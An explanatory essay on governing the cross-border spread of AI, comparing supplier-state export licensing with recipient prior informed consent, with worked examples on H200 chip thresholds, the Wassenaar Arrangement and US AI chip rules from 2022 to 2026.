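# Supplier Licensing and Recipient Consent in the Cross-Border Spread of AI

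## Two ways of deciding whether technology may cross a border

Governments restrict trade in many things that can do serious harm, including weapons, toxic chemicals and, since 2022, the most powerful AI chips. They do so in two main ways. *Export licensing* makes a transfer unlawful unless the exporting state authorises it. The United States controls AI chips this way, and some forty states coordinate similar controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. *Prior informed consent* (PIC) bars a transfer until the receiving state has been told of the hazard and has agreed. The Rotterdam, Basel and Cartagena treaties apply versions of PIC to hazardous chemicals, hazardous waste and genetically modified organisms.

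Governments have so far handled the spread of AI mainly through export licensing. Whether recipient consent should replace or supplement licensing depends on how each works and on what is crossing the border.

### Two shipments

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a pesticide to a distributor abroad. Several governments have banned the product at home, and the parties to the Rotterdam Convention have added it to the treaty's list of chemicals that need consent. A listed pesticide can still be traded, as Chasek (2023) points out in *The Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure*, but each party must file a decision on whether it will accept future imports. As the treaty's secretariat explains in *The Prior Informed Consent (PIC) Procedure*, it publishes those decisions every six months, and exporting parties must make sure that no shipment violates them. If the importing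 government has filed a refusal, the sale cannot go ahead, even if the manufacturer's own government has no objection. The reasoning is that the people who spray the pesticide, and the soil and water it ends up in, are in the importing country. Many developing countries also lacked the staff and laws to assess such chemicals themselves, which according to Chasek is a large part of why the treaty exists.

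If a Malaysian company orders several racks of Nvidia chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, the sale has, since 19 November 2026, needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls. BIS can refuse the licence even if the Malaysian government wants the sale to go ahead. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as the other countries that BIS added on that date, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. BIS's stated reason for adding the five countries was the risk of *diversion*, the movement of an exported item to a user or use that the licence did not allow. Here the concern is that the chips, or their computing power, will end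 up serving China. BIS wants to prevent harm to American security, and it considers Malaysia as a place from which the chips might be diverted.

### Supplier, recipient and third states

Both cases involve a *supplier state*, the state from whose territory, or under whose law, a technology is exported. The definition includes law as well as territory because US controls extend to certain chips that factories in other countries make with American technology, so a chip can need a US licence without ever having been in the United States. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of this provision in November 2026, while deleting much else.

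The *recipient state* is the state into which the technology is sent, or whose residents gain access to it. These are normally the same country for a drum of pesticide, but they can differ for AI. If a Chinese firm rents time on chips that were sent to Malaysia, both Malaysia and China are recipient states. A *re-export* is a shipment of an item from the recipient state to another state. Supplier states often require a licence for re-exports too, and unlicensed re-export is a common form of diversion.

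A *third state* is neither supplier nor recipient, but the transfer could harm it. One example is a country downstream on a shared river. Another is a country whose hospitals suffer a cyberattack planned with a model whose transfer two other governments approved.

### Being told, being asked and having to agree

Notification, consultation and consent give a government very different amounts of power over a transfer. *Notification* means that someone must tell the government about the transfer. *Consultation* means that the government can give its view before another government decides. *Consent* means that the transfer cannot lawfully happen until the government has agreed.

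Notice, consultation and consent all appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. This US rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The Bureau (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and removed most of it in November 2026. Exporters could have sent small quantities of chips to most countries without a licence if they notified BIS. A recipient government could have offered assurances that it would protect the chips, and BIS could then have raised that country's allowance by up to 100 per cent. This is consultation, because the recipient could make its case but BIS kept the decision. For larger quantities, exporters would have needed a licence, which is a form of consent. Both the notice and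 the consent involved the US government, not the recipient's.

In the same document, BIS describes a "notification" exception for certain chips going to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In practice the exporter is asking permission, because BIS reviews each notice for security risks and speaks of approving it. Labels like this can mislead, so a useful test for any regime is what happens if the government that receives the notice objects or never replies.

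### Four possible arrangements

With two states that may or may not hold a veto, there are four ways to arrange the decision.

| Who decides | What must happen before the transfer | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier state | The supplier state grants a licence | US licensing of AI chips |
| Recipient state | The recipient state agrees, knowing the hazard | Rotterdam Convention, for listed chemicals |
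| Both | The supplier state licenses and the recipient state agrees | Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, in practice |
| Neither | Nothing | Open-weight AI models under US export rules |

The table simplifies in at least one respect, because a regime can have one government decide and another enforce the decision. Under the Rotterdam Convention, the recipient decides, but the supplier state has to pass the decision on to its exporters and customs officers and make sure they obey it.

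A system in which both states must approve is called *dual authorisation*. The H200 is an imperfect example, because Washington and Beijing each acted for their own reasons and no agreement between them sets out a joint procedure. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The news site Tom's Hardware judged that Nvidia was unlikely to restart large-scale production of the H200 without strong approval from regulators in both countries.

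An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted these models while restricting others. BIS reasoned that the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It cited small research groups that use open models to study safety and small firms that build translation tools on them. BIS said it would keep watching for heightened risks.

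### What crosses the border in AI

A pesticide is a substance in a container, but with AI, three different things can cross a border, and a state has much more power to stop some of them than others.

*Chips* are the closest to an ordinary good. Advanced AI chips are processors that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and developers train the largest models on thousands of them at once over several months. The chips have serial numbers and buyers, customs officers can inspect them, and they need buildings with a lot of electricity. The controls still have gaps. BIS cites reporting that Chinese companies bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. Even so, someone has to buy and move each additional chip that gets through.

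*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful answers, and the model's software produces nothing meaningful without them. Anyone with a copy can run the model, given suitable hardware, and can more easily remove the safeguards its developer built in. The weights are stored as files that are easy to move. The largest version of Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Today's leading models are bigger but still easy to carry. BIS wrote in 2025 that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". Border checks can do almost nothing to stop this, but a state can regulate the companies that hold the weights, requiring them to guard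 the files and seek permission before storing them abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule did this for unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and BIS withdrew that control along with most of the rule in November 2026.

With *remote access*, a user in one country sends data over a network to chips or models in another country and gets results back, so nothing is shipped. The user might rent the chips to train or run a model of their choice, or might send questions to somebody else's model through a website or programming interface. In both cases, the operator keeps the chips and can cut off the service at any time. Someone who only sends questions to another company's model does not receive its weights, but a customer who trains a model on rented chips can normally download the resulting weights and keep them after the rental ends.

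This kind of access fits badly into laws written for goods. BIS took the position in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export within its rules, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not lawfully buy a chip could therefore rent one in a neighbouring country. In the press release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau gave its aim as stopping firms from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's name for AI in general.)

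BIS regulates the renting out of computing power indirectly, without declaring it an export. It created an *end-use control*, a licence requirement triggered by what an item will be used for, or by whom, and not only by its type or destination. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement also covers later transfers and changes of use. The state therefore still controls the hardware, because that is the part it can reach. The AI Diffusion Rule had placed no new restrictions on using models through applications and programming interfaces.

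### Measuring chips: total processing performance

"Large amounts of computing power" needs a number, and the US rules express it as *total processing performance* (TPP). For a single chip:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. Chips can handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so without that factor a manufacturer could double a chip's score by quoting its speed in the smaller format.

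Take Nvidia's H200, one of the chips in dispute between Washington and Beijing. The specifications that Nvidia publishes give it 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips over zeros in the data. The US measure leaves the shortcut out, which halves the rate to 1,979 trillion:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The South China Morning Post reports the same TPP, citing Bernstein Research. Calculating it with 16-bit operations gives the same result, because the rate halves and the bit length doubles. The think tank IFP reports in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that the older H100 has the same processing performance, so the figure applies to both chips.

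Regulators use TPP to decide which individual chips to control, and a score of 4,800 is enough to bring a data-centre chip under the strictest US category. They also add up the TPP of many chips to set a ceiling on a whole shipment, data centre or country. Two of these ceilings come up repeatedly in the debate:

- The November 2026 rule applies when a data centre, or a set of linked ones, provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from the embargoed countries. 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is about 760 chips.
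- The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, outside its various exceptions. 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is about 50,000 chips.

Each H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the smaller number of chips would use roughly half a megawatt and the larger about 35 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures only peak arithmetic speed. The H200 and the H100 have the same TPP, but the H200 has nearly twice the memory, and Nvidia claims that it runs large language models up to twice as fast. A chip's TPP is easy to calculate from its data sheet, but limiting it does not determine how much useful work the recipient gets.

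### What the disagreement turns on

People who favour supplier licensing and people who favour recipient consent often worry about different victims. If an imported technology mainly endangers those who live where it is used, there is an obvious argument for letting their government decide. If the danger is that the recipient, or someone who obtains the technology from the recipient, will use it against others, the recipient's consent does little to protect them. AI can plausibly do both kinds of harm. Neither model gives third states a say in the decision, which complicates the case for each.

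There is also a legal dispute about what a treaty right of consent would add. A state can already pass laws on what enters its territory, and it may not need a treaty to turn away a chip or forbid a service. Supporters of a treaty right have to show what it would provide that domestic law does not, perhaps information about the hazard or a duty on supplier states to help enforce a refusal.

Both approaches are hard to enforce. A supplier state may license a chip and lose track of it after delivery. A recipient state may refuse a model, but its residents may download the weights anyway or use the model from a server abroad. How much these failures matter depends partly on whether the aim is to stop a transfer altogether or to make it slower, smaller and more expensive.

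## The case for letting the supplier state decide

Governments that license exports mostly worry about the harm a buyer might do to others. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and *dual-use* items (those with both civilian and military uses), state in its *Basic Documents* (2015) that transfers should not contribute to "military capabilities that undermine international and regional security and stability". The US government has a narrower, national version of this aim for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that extended licensing to Malaysia and four other countries, is meant to stop certain foreign actors from using computing power based on American technology to "threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

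If that is the danger, the recipient's consent does nothing to reduce it. A government that plans to attack its neighbour will agree to import missile parts. Wassenaar members use a checklist to judge whether a country is building up a dangerous stock of weapons. It covers why the country wants the weapons, whether it might use them offensively, whether it is buying more than it needs and whether it hopes to copy them. The recipient government is an unreliable source on all of these.

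The supplier state also tends to know more. The company that makes a machine understands what it can do, and its sales staff deal with the customer. Wassenaar members publish a list of warning signs for exporters, such as a buyer who seems not to understand the product, turns down the usual installation and training, or offers far more than the normal price. Licensing officers can add what their intelligence services have found and what other governments have refused. A small importing country may have little of this information, although it probably knows its own companies better. Supplier states need its help too, because the Wassenaar guidelines for the most sensitive items allow visits to a foreign buyer before licensing only with the recipient country's consent.

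Supplier control is also easier to administer when few firms make the item. If companies in five countries make a machine that buyers in 150 countries want, five licensing offices can cover the whole trade. A consent system would need a competent office in every country that might buy, and one careless recipient could pass the machine on. The supply of advanced chips is nearly this concentrated. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan among the places that control key chokepoints in the supply chain for AI and semiconductors. Because control is spread among these places, CSIS expects limited results from the United States acting alone. The case for supplier control is therefore strongest when suppliers act together.

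### How a licence application works

Suppose a Norwegian company wants to sell seabed-mapping sonar to a port authority in Chile. The company first checks the *control list*, which sets out the items that need a licence. The list defines items by their technical properties, so the company may need a licence for one sonar but not for a weaker model.

The government then considers the destination. For less sensitive items, it may issue a *general licence*, which lets exporters ship to a group of approved countries without applying each time. A *global licence* gives one named exporter similar freedom. Both require the exporter to keep records that officials can check later. Other sales need an *individual licence* for particular goods and a named end user.

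Exporting even unlisted sonar may require permission because of its end use. Under a 2003 understanding, Wassenaar members require authorisation to export unlisted dual-use items to a country under an arms embargo if the authorities tell the exporter that the items may have a military use. An exporter who knows of such a use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. Chile is under no such embargo, so these requirements would not apply to the Norwegian company.

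If the sale needs an individual licence, the port authority signs an *end-user statement*, which lists the exporter, the user, the goods, their quantity and their intended use. The Norwegian government may ask for further promises, for example that the sonar will stay at the port, that inspectors may visit, or that the port authority will not re-export it without Norway's approval.

Licensing officers then check whether a port of that size needs so many units, whether the middlemen are reliable and whether another government has turned down a similar sale. They may consult the intelligence services, consider how well Chile controls its own exports, or send someone to confirm that the buyer exists. They can attach conditions to the licence, such as proof of delivery.

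The supplier state can retain a say long after the sale. If the port authority has promised not to re-export without approval and later wants to sell the sonar to a firm in Peru, it has to ask Norway first. For military equipment, such promises generally remain in force while the equipment is usable. But Norway's power depends on a promise made by someone in another country, and Wassenaar members acknowledge that buyers have forged end-user documents.

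Licensing can also cover technology that is never physically shipped. In 2006, Wassenaar members agreed on good practice for controlling technology sent electronically or passed on by word of mouth, with exemptions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain. The public-domain exemption makes these controls hard to apply to an AI model once its developer has published the weights.

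### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

Western suppliers began coordinating their licensing in 1949 through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. According to Chen and Tozzi, writing in Just Security in July 2026, the United States and sixteen allies used this informal body to restrict sales of arms and dual-use technology to the Soviet bloc. Members kept common lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto another's request to make an exception for goods under the strictest embargo.

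After the Cold War, CoCom's members decided that an East-West embargo no longer made sense. They agreed in November 1993 to close CoCom and did so on 31 March 1994. Until they had a replacement, they kept applying the old lists through their national laws. Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia joined the talks on a successor in September 1995. Negotiators settled the outline that December in the Dutch town of Wassenaar. They broke off the first full meeting in April 1996 for lack of consensus and finished in July with 33 founding members.

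The Wassenaar Arrangement now has 42 members, including Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and, since the end of 2017, India. China is not a member. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), a diplomatic source in Vienna said that Beijing had never applied, but Bromley and Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in June 2026 that it had applied and that its application had stalled.

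Members of the Arrangement, which is not a treaty, promise to apply two common lists through their own laws, one for munitions and one for dual-use items. To choose dual-use items, they ask whether an item is important to military capabilities, whether countries outside the group can supply it, and whether they can control its export effectively and define it clearly. The dual-use list contains a Sensitive List, which contains a Very Sensitive List. Many non-members copy the lists, and China has drawn on them for its own controls.

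The group makes every decision by consensus, including changes to the lists and the admission of new members, so any one of its 42 members can block a change to the lists. But the decision to license a particular sale is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", so the other 41 members cannot stop a sale even if they all object.

In place of CoCom's veto, members notify one another about their dealings with countries outside the group.

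| Items | What members report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use list | Licences refused, as totals | Twice a year |
| Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Each licence refused | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 |
| Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Licences granted or transfers made, as totals | Twice a year |
| Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Approval of a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the past three years | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 |
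| Main types of conventional arms | Deliveries | Every six months |

A refusal by one member does not oblige the others to refuse. If Japan turns down a sale and Italy then approves an essentially identical one, Italy only has to tell the group within two months. This requirement may still discourage undercutting, since a government would have to disclose that it approved a sale its partner thought too dangerous.

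Without a veto, a supplier state that objects to a partner's sale has to persuade the partner to block it. In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which manufacturers need to make the most advanced chips, from the Dutch company ASML. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, but only the Dutch government could refuse the licence. The US government campaigned for a refusal, according to The Star, and ASML never delivered the machine.

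Recipients outside the group have no part in this. Members confidentially share information about how non-members acquire technology, which companies they use and which of their projects cause concern. They do brief outsiders on changes to the lists. Joining is difficult for a country that only buys, because one criterion is whether an applicant produces or exports arms or industrial equipment. Chinese officials have long complained that the group lacks inclusiveness and transparency.

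### The Russian veto and the controls that went round it

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to block additions to the lists. Bromley and Maletta report that members have failed to adopt several major proposals. Members discussed areas including quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) without agreeing on new listings. Russia has also been holding up applicants for membership, including Montenegro, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

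The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot expel Russia. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains that the Arrangement has no expulsion procedure, and that any attempt would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia.

Wassenaar Arrangement members continue to work on less contentious items. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also removed certain temperature sensors that they thought no longer had military significance.

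Meanwhile, like-minded members have put the blocked controls into their own laws. France did so for quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February 2024, followed by Britain in March and Canada in June. In September 2024 the United States added its own controls and created a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent ones. CSIS counted eleven such countries at the time. The exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for all of them. It gives other governments a commercial reason to match the American list.

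The European Commission can amend the EU's common dual-use list by itself, but only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted under treaties or in groups such as Wassenaar. Because Russia was blocking new entries, Wassenaar had made no decision for the Commission to copy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) says that on 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated this as enough, even though Wassenaar had not adopted the entries. The law firm Covington calls this situation "Wassenaar minus one" in *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026). The Commission's approach stretches the wording somewhat, particularly for Cyprus, which belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar.

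The Commission used the same route again in 2026. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the new entries include chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, which extends the method to AI hardware. The update appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 19 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* by the trade software company AEB.

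National discretion made all this possible, since no government needs Russia's permission to tighten its own law. But separate lists leave gaps. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, pointed out in 2024 that goods controlled in one EU country can move freely to another with weaker controls and be exported from there. A common EU list closes that route but doesn't address differences between EU controls and those of suppliers elsewhere.

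Experts disagree about whether to replace the Wassenaar Arrangement. Chen and Tozzi think its design is inadequate for present geopolitics and want like-minded countries to create a new group. Bromley and Maletta, writing a month earlier, saw the lack of support for earlier proposals for new groups as a sign that the existing ones still play a unique role. They point out that Wassenaar gave governments a forum to discuss controls that they later adopted on their own. Their view fits the record since 2022 better, but it assumes that the main suppliers keep participating. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. A lasting American withdrawal could do more damage than the Russian veto, which other members have learned to work around.

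### Whose interest the supplier serves

The case for supplier control assumes that what suits the supplier also makes other countries safer, but the supplier's commercial interests can conflict with that safety. At a US Senate hearing on Wassenaar in April 2000, William Reinsch, then the under secretary of commerce for export administration, said the most advanced industrial members saw China as "a market that they will service". ASML still earned 27 per cent of its revenue in China in 2025, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, which lists the commercial cost to national champions among the reasons the Netherlands and Japan are wary of acting alone.

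A supplier may also refuse sales for reasons that have little to do with danger. Bromley and Maletta write that the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China, and that China has used its own to respond to American tariffs and to punish Japan for statements about Taiwan. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) reports that in July 2026 China's commerce ministry barred exports of dual-use items to fourteen EU entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, but its spokesperson also called the measures a response to EU sanctions on fourteen companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. The matching numbers suggest retaliation more than a separate judgement about each company.

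Defenders of licensing can answer that governments are supposed to weigh commercial interests. Salazar (2024), writing for the Elcano Royal Institute, describes the main goal of Wassenaar and its sister groups for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology as balancing "legitimate commercial interests with common security concerns". Wassenaar members also promise not to impede genuine civilian trade. Most dual-use exports go to ordinary factories and laboratories, so a licensing office that ignored commerce would refuse far too many of them. National law can also set limits. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the US statute confines controls to genuine national security concerns and specific foreign policy objectives.

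This answer shows that commercial considerations belong in licensing, but it does less to show that the supplier will give them the right weight. The supplier's companies collect the profit from a sale, while much of the risk may fall on people in other countries, who have no vote in the supplier state and no access to the confidential exchanges between members. The phrase "foreign policy objectives" is also broad enough to cover a good deal of bargaining. The denial notices provide some check, but only from other suppliers, who may have commercial interests of their own.

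### When buyers have another source

Supplier control also depends on the supplier staying ahead. The Wassenaar selection criteria reflect this by counting availability outside the group against listing an item, and members can drop items that become widely available. But refusing to sell gives the buyer a reason to develop its own version. The Star describes exclusion from Wassenaar as a driving force behind China's pursuit of self-reliance in defence technology, and China is now a key producer of semiconductors and quantum computing components. Chen and Tozzi note that Chinese firms have made more advanced chips than their older lithography machines would otherwise allow by patterning the same layer several times.

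Controls can still be useful, because a refusal can delay the buyer by years and a workaround may be slow and expensive. But the supplier has to weigh that delay against the chance of creating a competitor that will sell to anyone.

Dominance can also shift from one state to another. China's hold on critical minerals has made Western governments recipients, and some states now object that Beijing has not adequately explained its controls. Under the argument for supplier discretion, they can object to China's reasons but have little ground to object to its procedure, because they also decide alone what may leave their territory.

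The argument is even harder to sustain for AI models. *Reforming Export Control Regimes*, an article in *Global Policy*, attributes part of the regimes' trouble to their origin in an age of physical goods and slower innovation, and counts AI among the intangible, fast-moving technologies they struggle to govern. A chip factory takes years to build and depends on equipment from a handful of companies. But if developers in several countries can each publish a capable model, a user refused by one supplier state can simply download a model from a developer in another.

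## How the United States has licensed AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Supplier control works better for chips than for models, and the United States has licensed exports of the most advanced chips since October 2022. The buyers it targets have changed since then. The first rules dealt mainly with China, the AI Diffusion Rule would have covered the whole world, and the rule of November 2026 added five countries and the data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

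A single order shows what each change meant. Suppose a Malaysian company wants 1,000 Nvidia H200s for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. At 15,832 TPP each, they add up to about 15.8 million TPP. The company might rent the chips to local businesses, or it might rent all of them to a company with its headquarters in China. Assume that the Chinese company has no military links and is not on any US blacklist, since either would trigger separate controls. (Nvidia only began selling the H200 in 2024, so the order is hypothetical under the earliest rules.)

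### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to export certain advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. It also restricted exports of the machines that make such chips, so that Chinese firms could not easily produce their own. BIS later explained in the AI Diffusion Rule that China could use the chips to design weapons and run mass surveillance. It thought that military and intelligence services could benefit from even a small number of chips, so it based the controls on the power of each chip rather than the size of the order.

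The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls a year later, describing the aim as restricting China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. Under the revised limits, a chip below the main threshold of 4,800 TPP still falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its *performance density* (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small, efficient chips.

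The October 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement to other countries that BIS lists as security, missile-technology or arms-embargo concerns. They required a licence for sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were going, so a Chinese firm could no longer lawfully avoid the controls by taking delivery through a foreign subsidiary.

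Malaysia was on none of these lists, so the seller needed no licence to send 1,000 H200s to the Malaysian company for local customers. The seller also needed no licence if the Malaysian company rented them all to the Chinese company, because BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. But from October 2023, the seller would have needed a US licence if the Chinese company had bought the chips for its own data centre next door.

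In October 2024, BIS let data centres in countries where chip exports required a licence apply to become *validated end users*. BIS checks each one once and then lets it receive chips without a separate licence for each order. In December, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had designed its earlier controls to keep even a few chips from reaching countries of concern. The AI Diffusion Rule, which it published on 15 January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, covered large quantities going to any other country. BIS argued that developers need large clusters of chips to train the most advanced models, and that a cluster abroad faces some risk of theft or diversion even in an allied country with good export controls. It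 also wanted foreign companies to have chips for useful work and American developers to be able to build data centres overseas.

It required a licence for every destination and then made exceptions according to where the buyer was based. Lawyers usually describe the result as three tiers, as in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
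|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States, 17 allies and partners, and Taiwan | Generally no licence for companies based there, if they certify that they will follow certain restrictions |
| 2 | Everywhere else, including Malaysia | Small orders without a licence; larger ones with a licence, up to a national allocation; more for validated companies |
| 3 | Macau and 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China | Existing strict controls continue |

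BIS chose the tier 1 countries partly for their measures against diversion and partly because it expected their companies to use AI in ways that helped the United States and its allies. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in tier 1. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were in the same tier as Malaysia.

Licensing officers would have reviewed a tier 2 buyer's application with a *presumption of approval*, granting the licence unless they found a reason not to. Once the country had reached its allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, they would have refused further applications. BIS planned to count installed chips, so a company could have replaced failed chips without using more of the allocation. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, which BIS would have used to track the remaining allocation.

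The Malaysian order was too small to need a licence. Under *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), each owner of chips could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or 1,699 H200s. The seller would have had to ship to the Malaysian company without using a distributor and obtain a signed statement that the company was within its limit. Because the order was above 3.2 million TPP, the seller would also have had to notify BIS before shipping.

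BIS set this ceiling well below the quantity needed to train the most advanced models. It associated the next generation of models with 10²⁶ training operations. 1,000 H200s would take more than three years to perform that many operations, even running without interruption at their peak 16-bit speed.

Renting all the chips to the Chinese company would not have changed the result. The low-volume exception excluded buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, but BIS applied this test to the owner of the chips, not the owner's customers. BIS did restrict some remote access by requiring tier 1 companies that bought chips without a licence to certify that they would not rent companies from outside tier 1 enough computing power to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. This addressed the training of leading models, which would need far more than 1,000 chips.

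### Validated companies and larger orders

A tier 2 company that wanted more chips could apply to become a *national validated end user*. It had to accept security requirements and disclose its business with government or military organisations in China and other embargoed countries. Several US government departments would then have reviewed the application.

A validated company's limit would have risen from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H200s) in early 2025 to 5.064 billion TPP (about 320,000 H200s) in 2027. BIS intended these limits to keep validated companies roughly a year, or one generation, behind the largest training clusters. Their chips would not have counted against the national allocation, and several companies in one country could each have had their own limit.

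Companies from tier 1 could apply for *universal* status, which would have let them build data centres in most of the world with a single authorisation. They could place at most 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside tier 1, and at most 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. These limits would have let American and allied cloud companies expand abroad while keeping most of their capacity in countries that the US government trusted.

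By offering assurances, a tier 2 government could have raised its national allocation to at most 1.58 billion TPP. One validated company could eventually have held more than three times that amount. A country that wanted large data centres therefore stood to gain more computing power from a company's application to BIS than from an agreement between governments.

### The control on model weights

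BIS used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as a rough measure of capability in its control on the weights of unpublished models, and said it would consider better measures as they became available. Licensing officers would have applied a *presumption of denial* to end users from outside tier 1, refusing a license unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise. This was much stricter than the policy on chips for tier 2.

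BIS adopted the stricter policy because weights are easy to copy, so their spread would be difficult to stop after even one leak. It gave the example of a terrorist group gaining permanent access to everything an advanced model could do.

If a company outside the United States trained a model on chips made with US technology, the weights could also need a US licence. Companies from tier 1 could store weights in most countries without a licence if the sites met specified security standards.

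BIS exempted any closed model that was less powerful than the best open-weight model, reasoning that nobody would have cause to steal the weaker one. Developers could also do a limited amount of further training on an open model without bringing it under the control. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it expected foreign developers to keep producing more powerful models. Each stronger open model they published could have exempted more closed American models from the licence requirement, so the reach of the US control would have depended partly on developers in China and elsewhere.

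### An unenforced rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and US allies had protested about the rule's effects. Recipient governments had no veto over the rule, but their objections may have helped stop it.

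BIS promised to replace the rule but left its text in the regulations. In June 2026, eCFR's *Regional stability*, an online copy of the relevant US regulations, still contained the worldwide licence requirement and the allocation of 790 million TPP per country. Morrison Foerster note that companies did not know whether some parts of the rule were still valid, because those parts restated earlier BIS guidance.

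Because BIS had decided not to enforce, the seller could ship 1,000 H200s to the Malaysian company without a licence, and the Malaysian company could rent them to local customers or to the Chinese company.

### Case-by-case sales to China

On 8 December 2025, as an article on JD Supra recounts, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. BIS followed on 15 January 2026 with its policy of case-by-case review. To qualify for it, applicants had to meet a long list of conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule:

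- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and must already be on sale in the United States. The H200 is below both limits, with a bandwidth of 4,800.
- The exports must not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or take factory capacity away from production for American users.
- The total computing power of that model of chip sent to China and Macau must not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
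- The chips must not go to military users or uses. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass model weights trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

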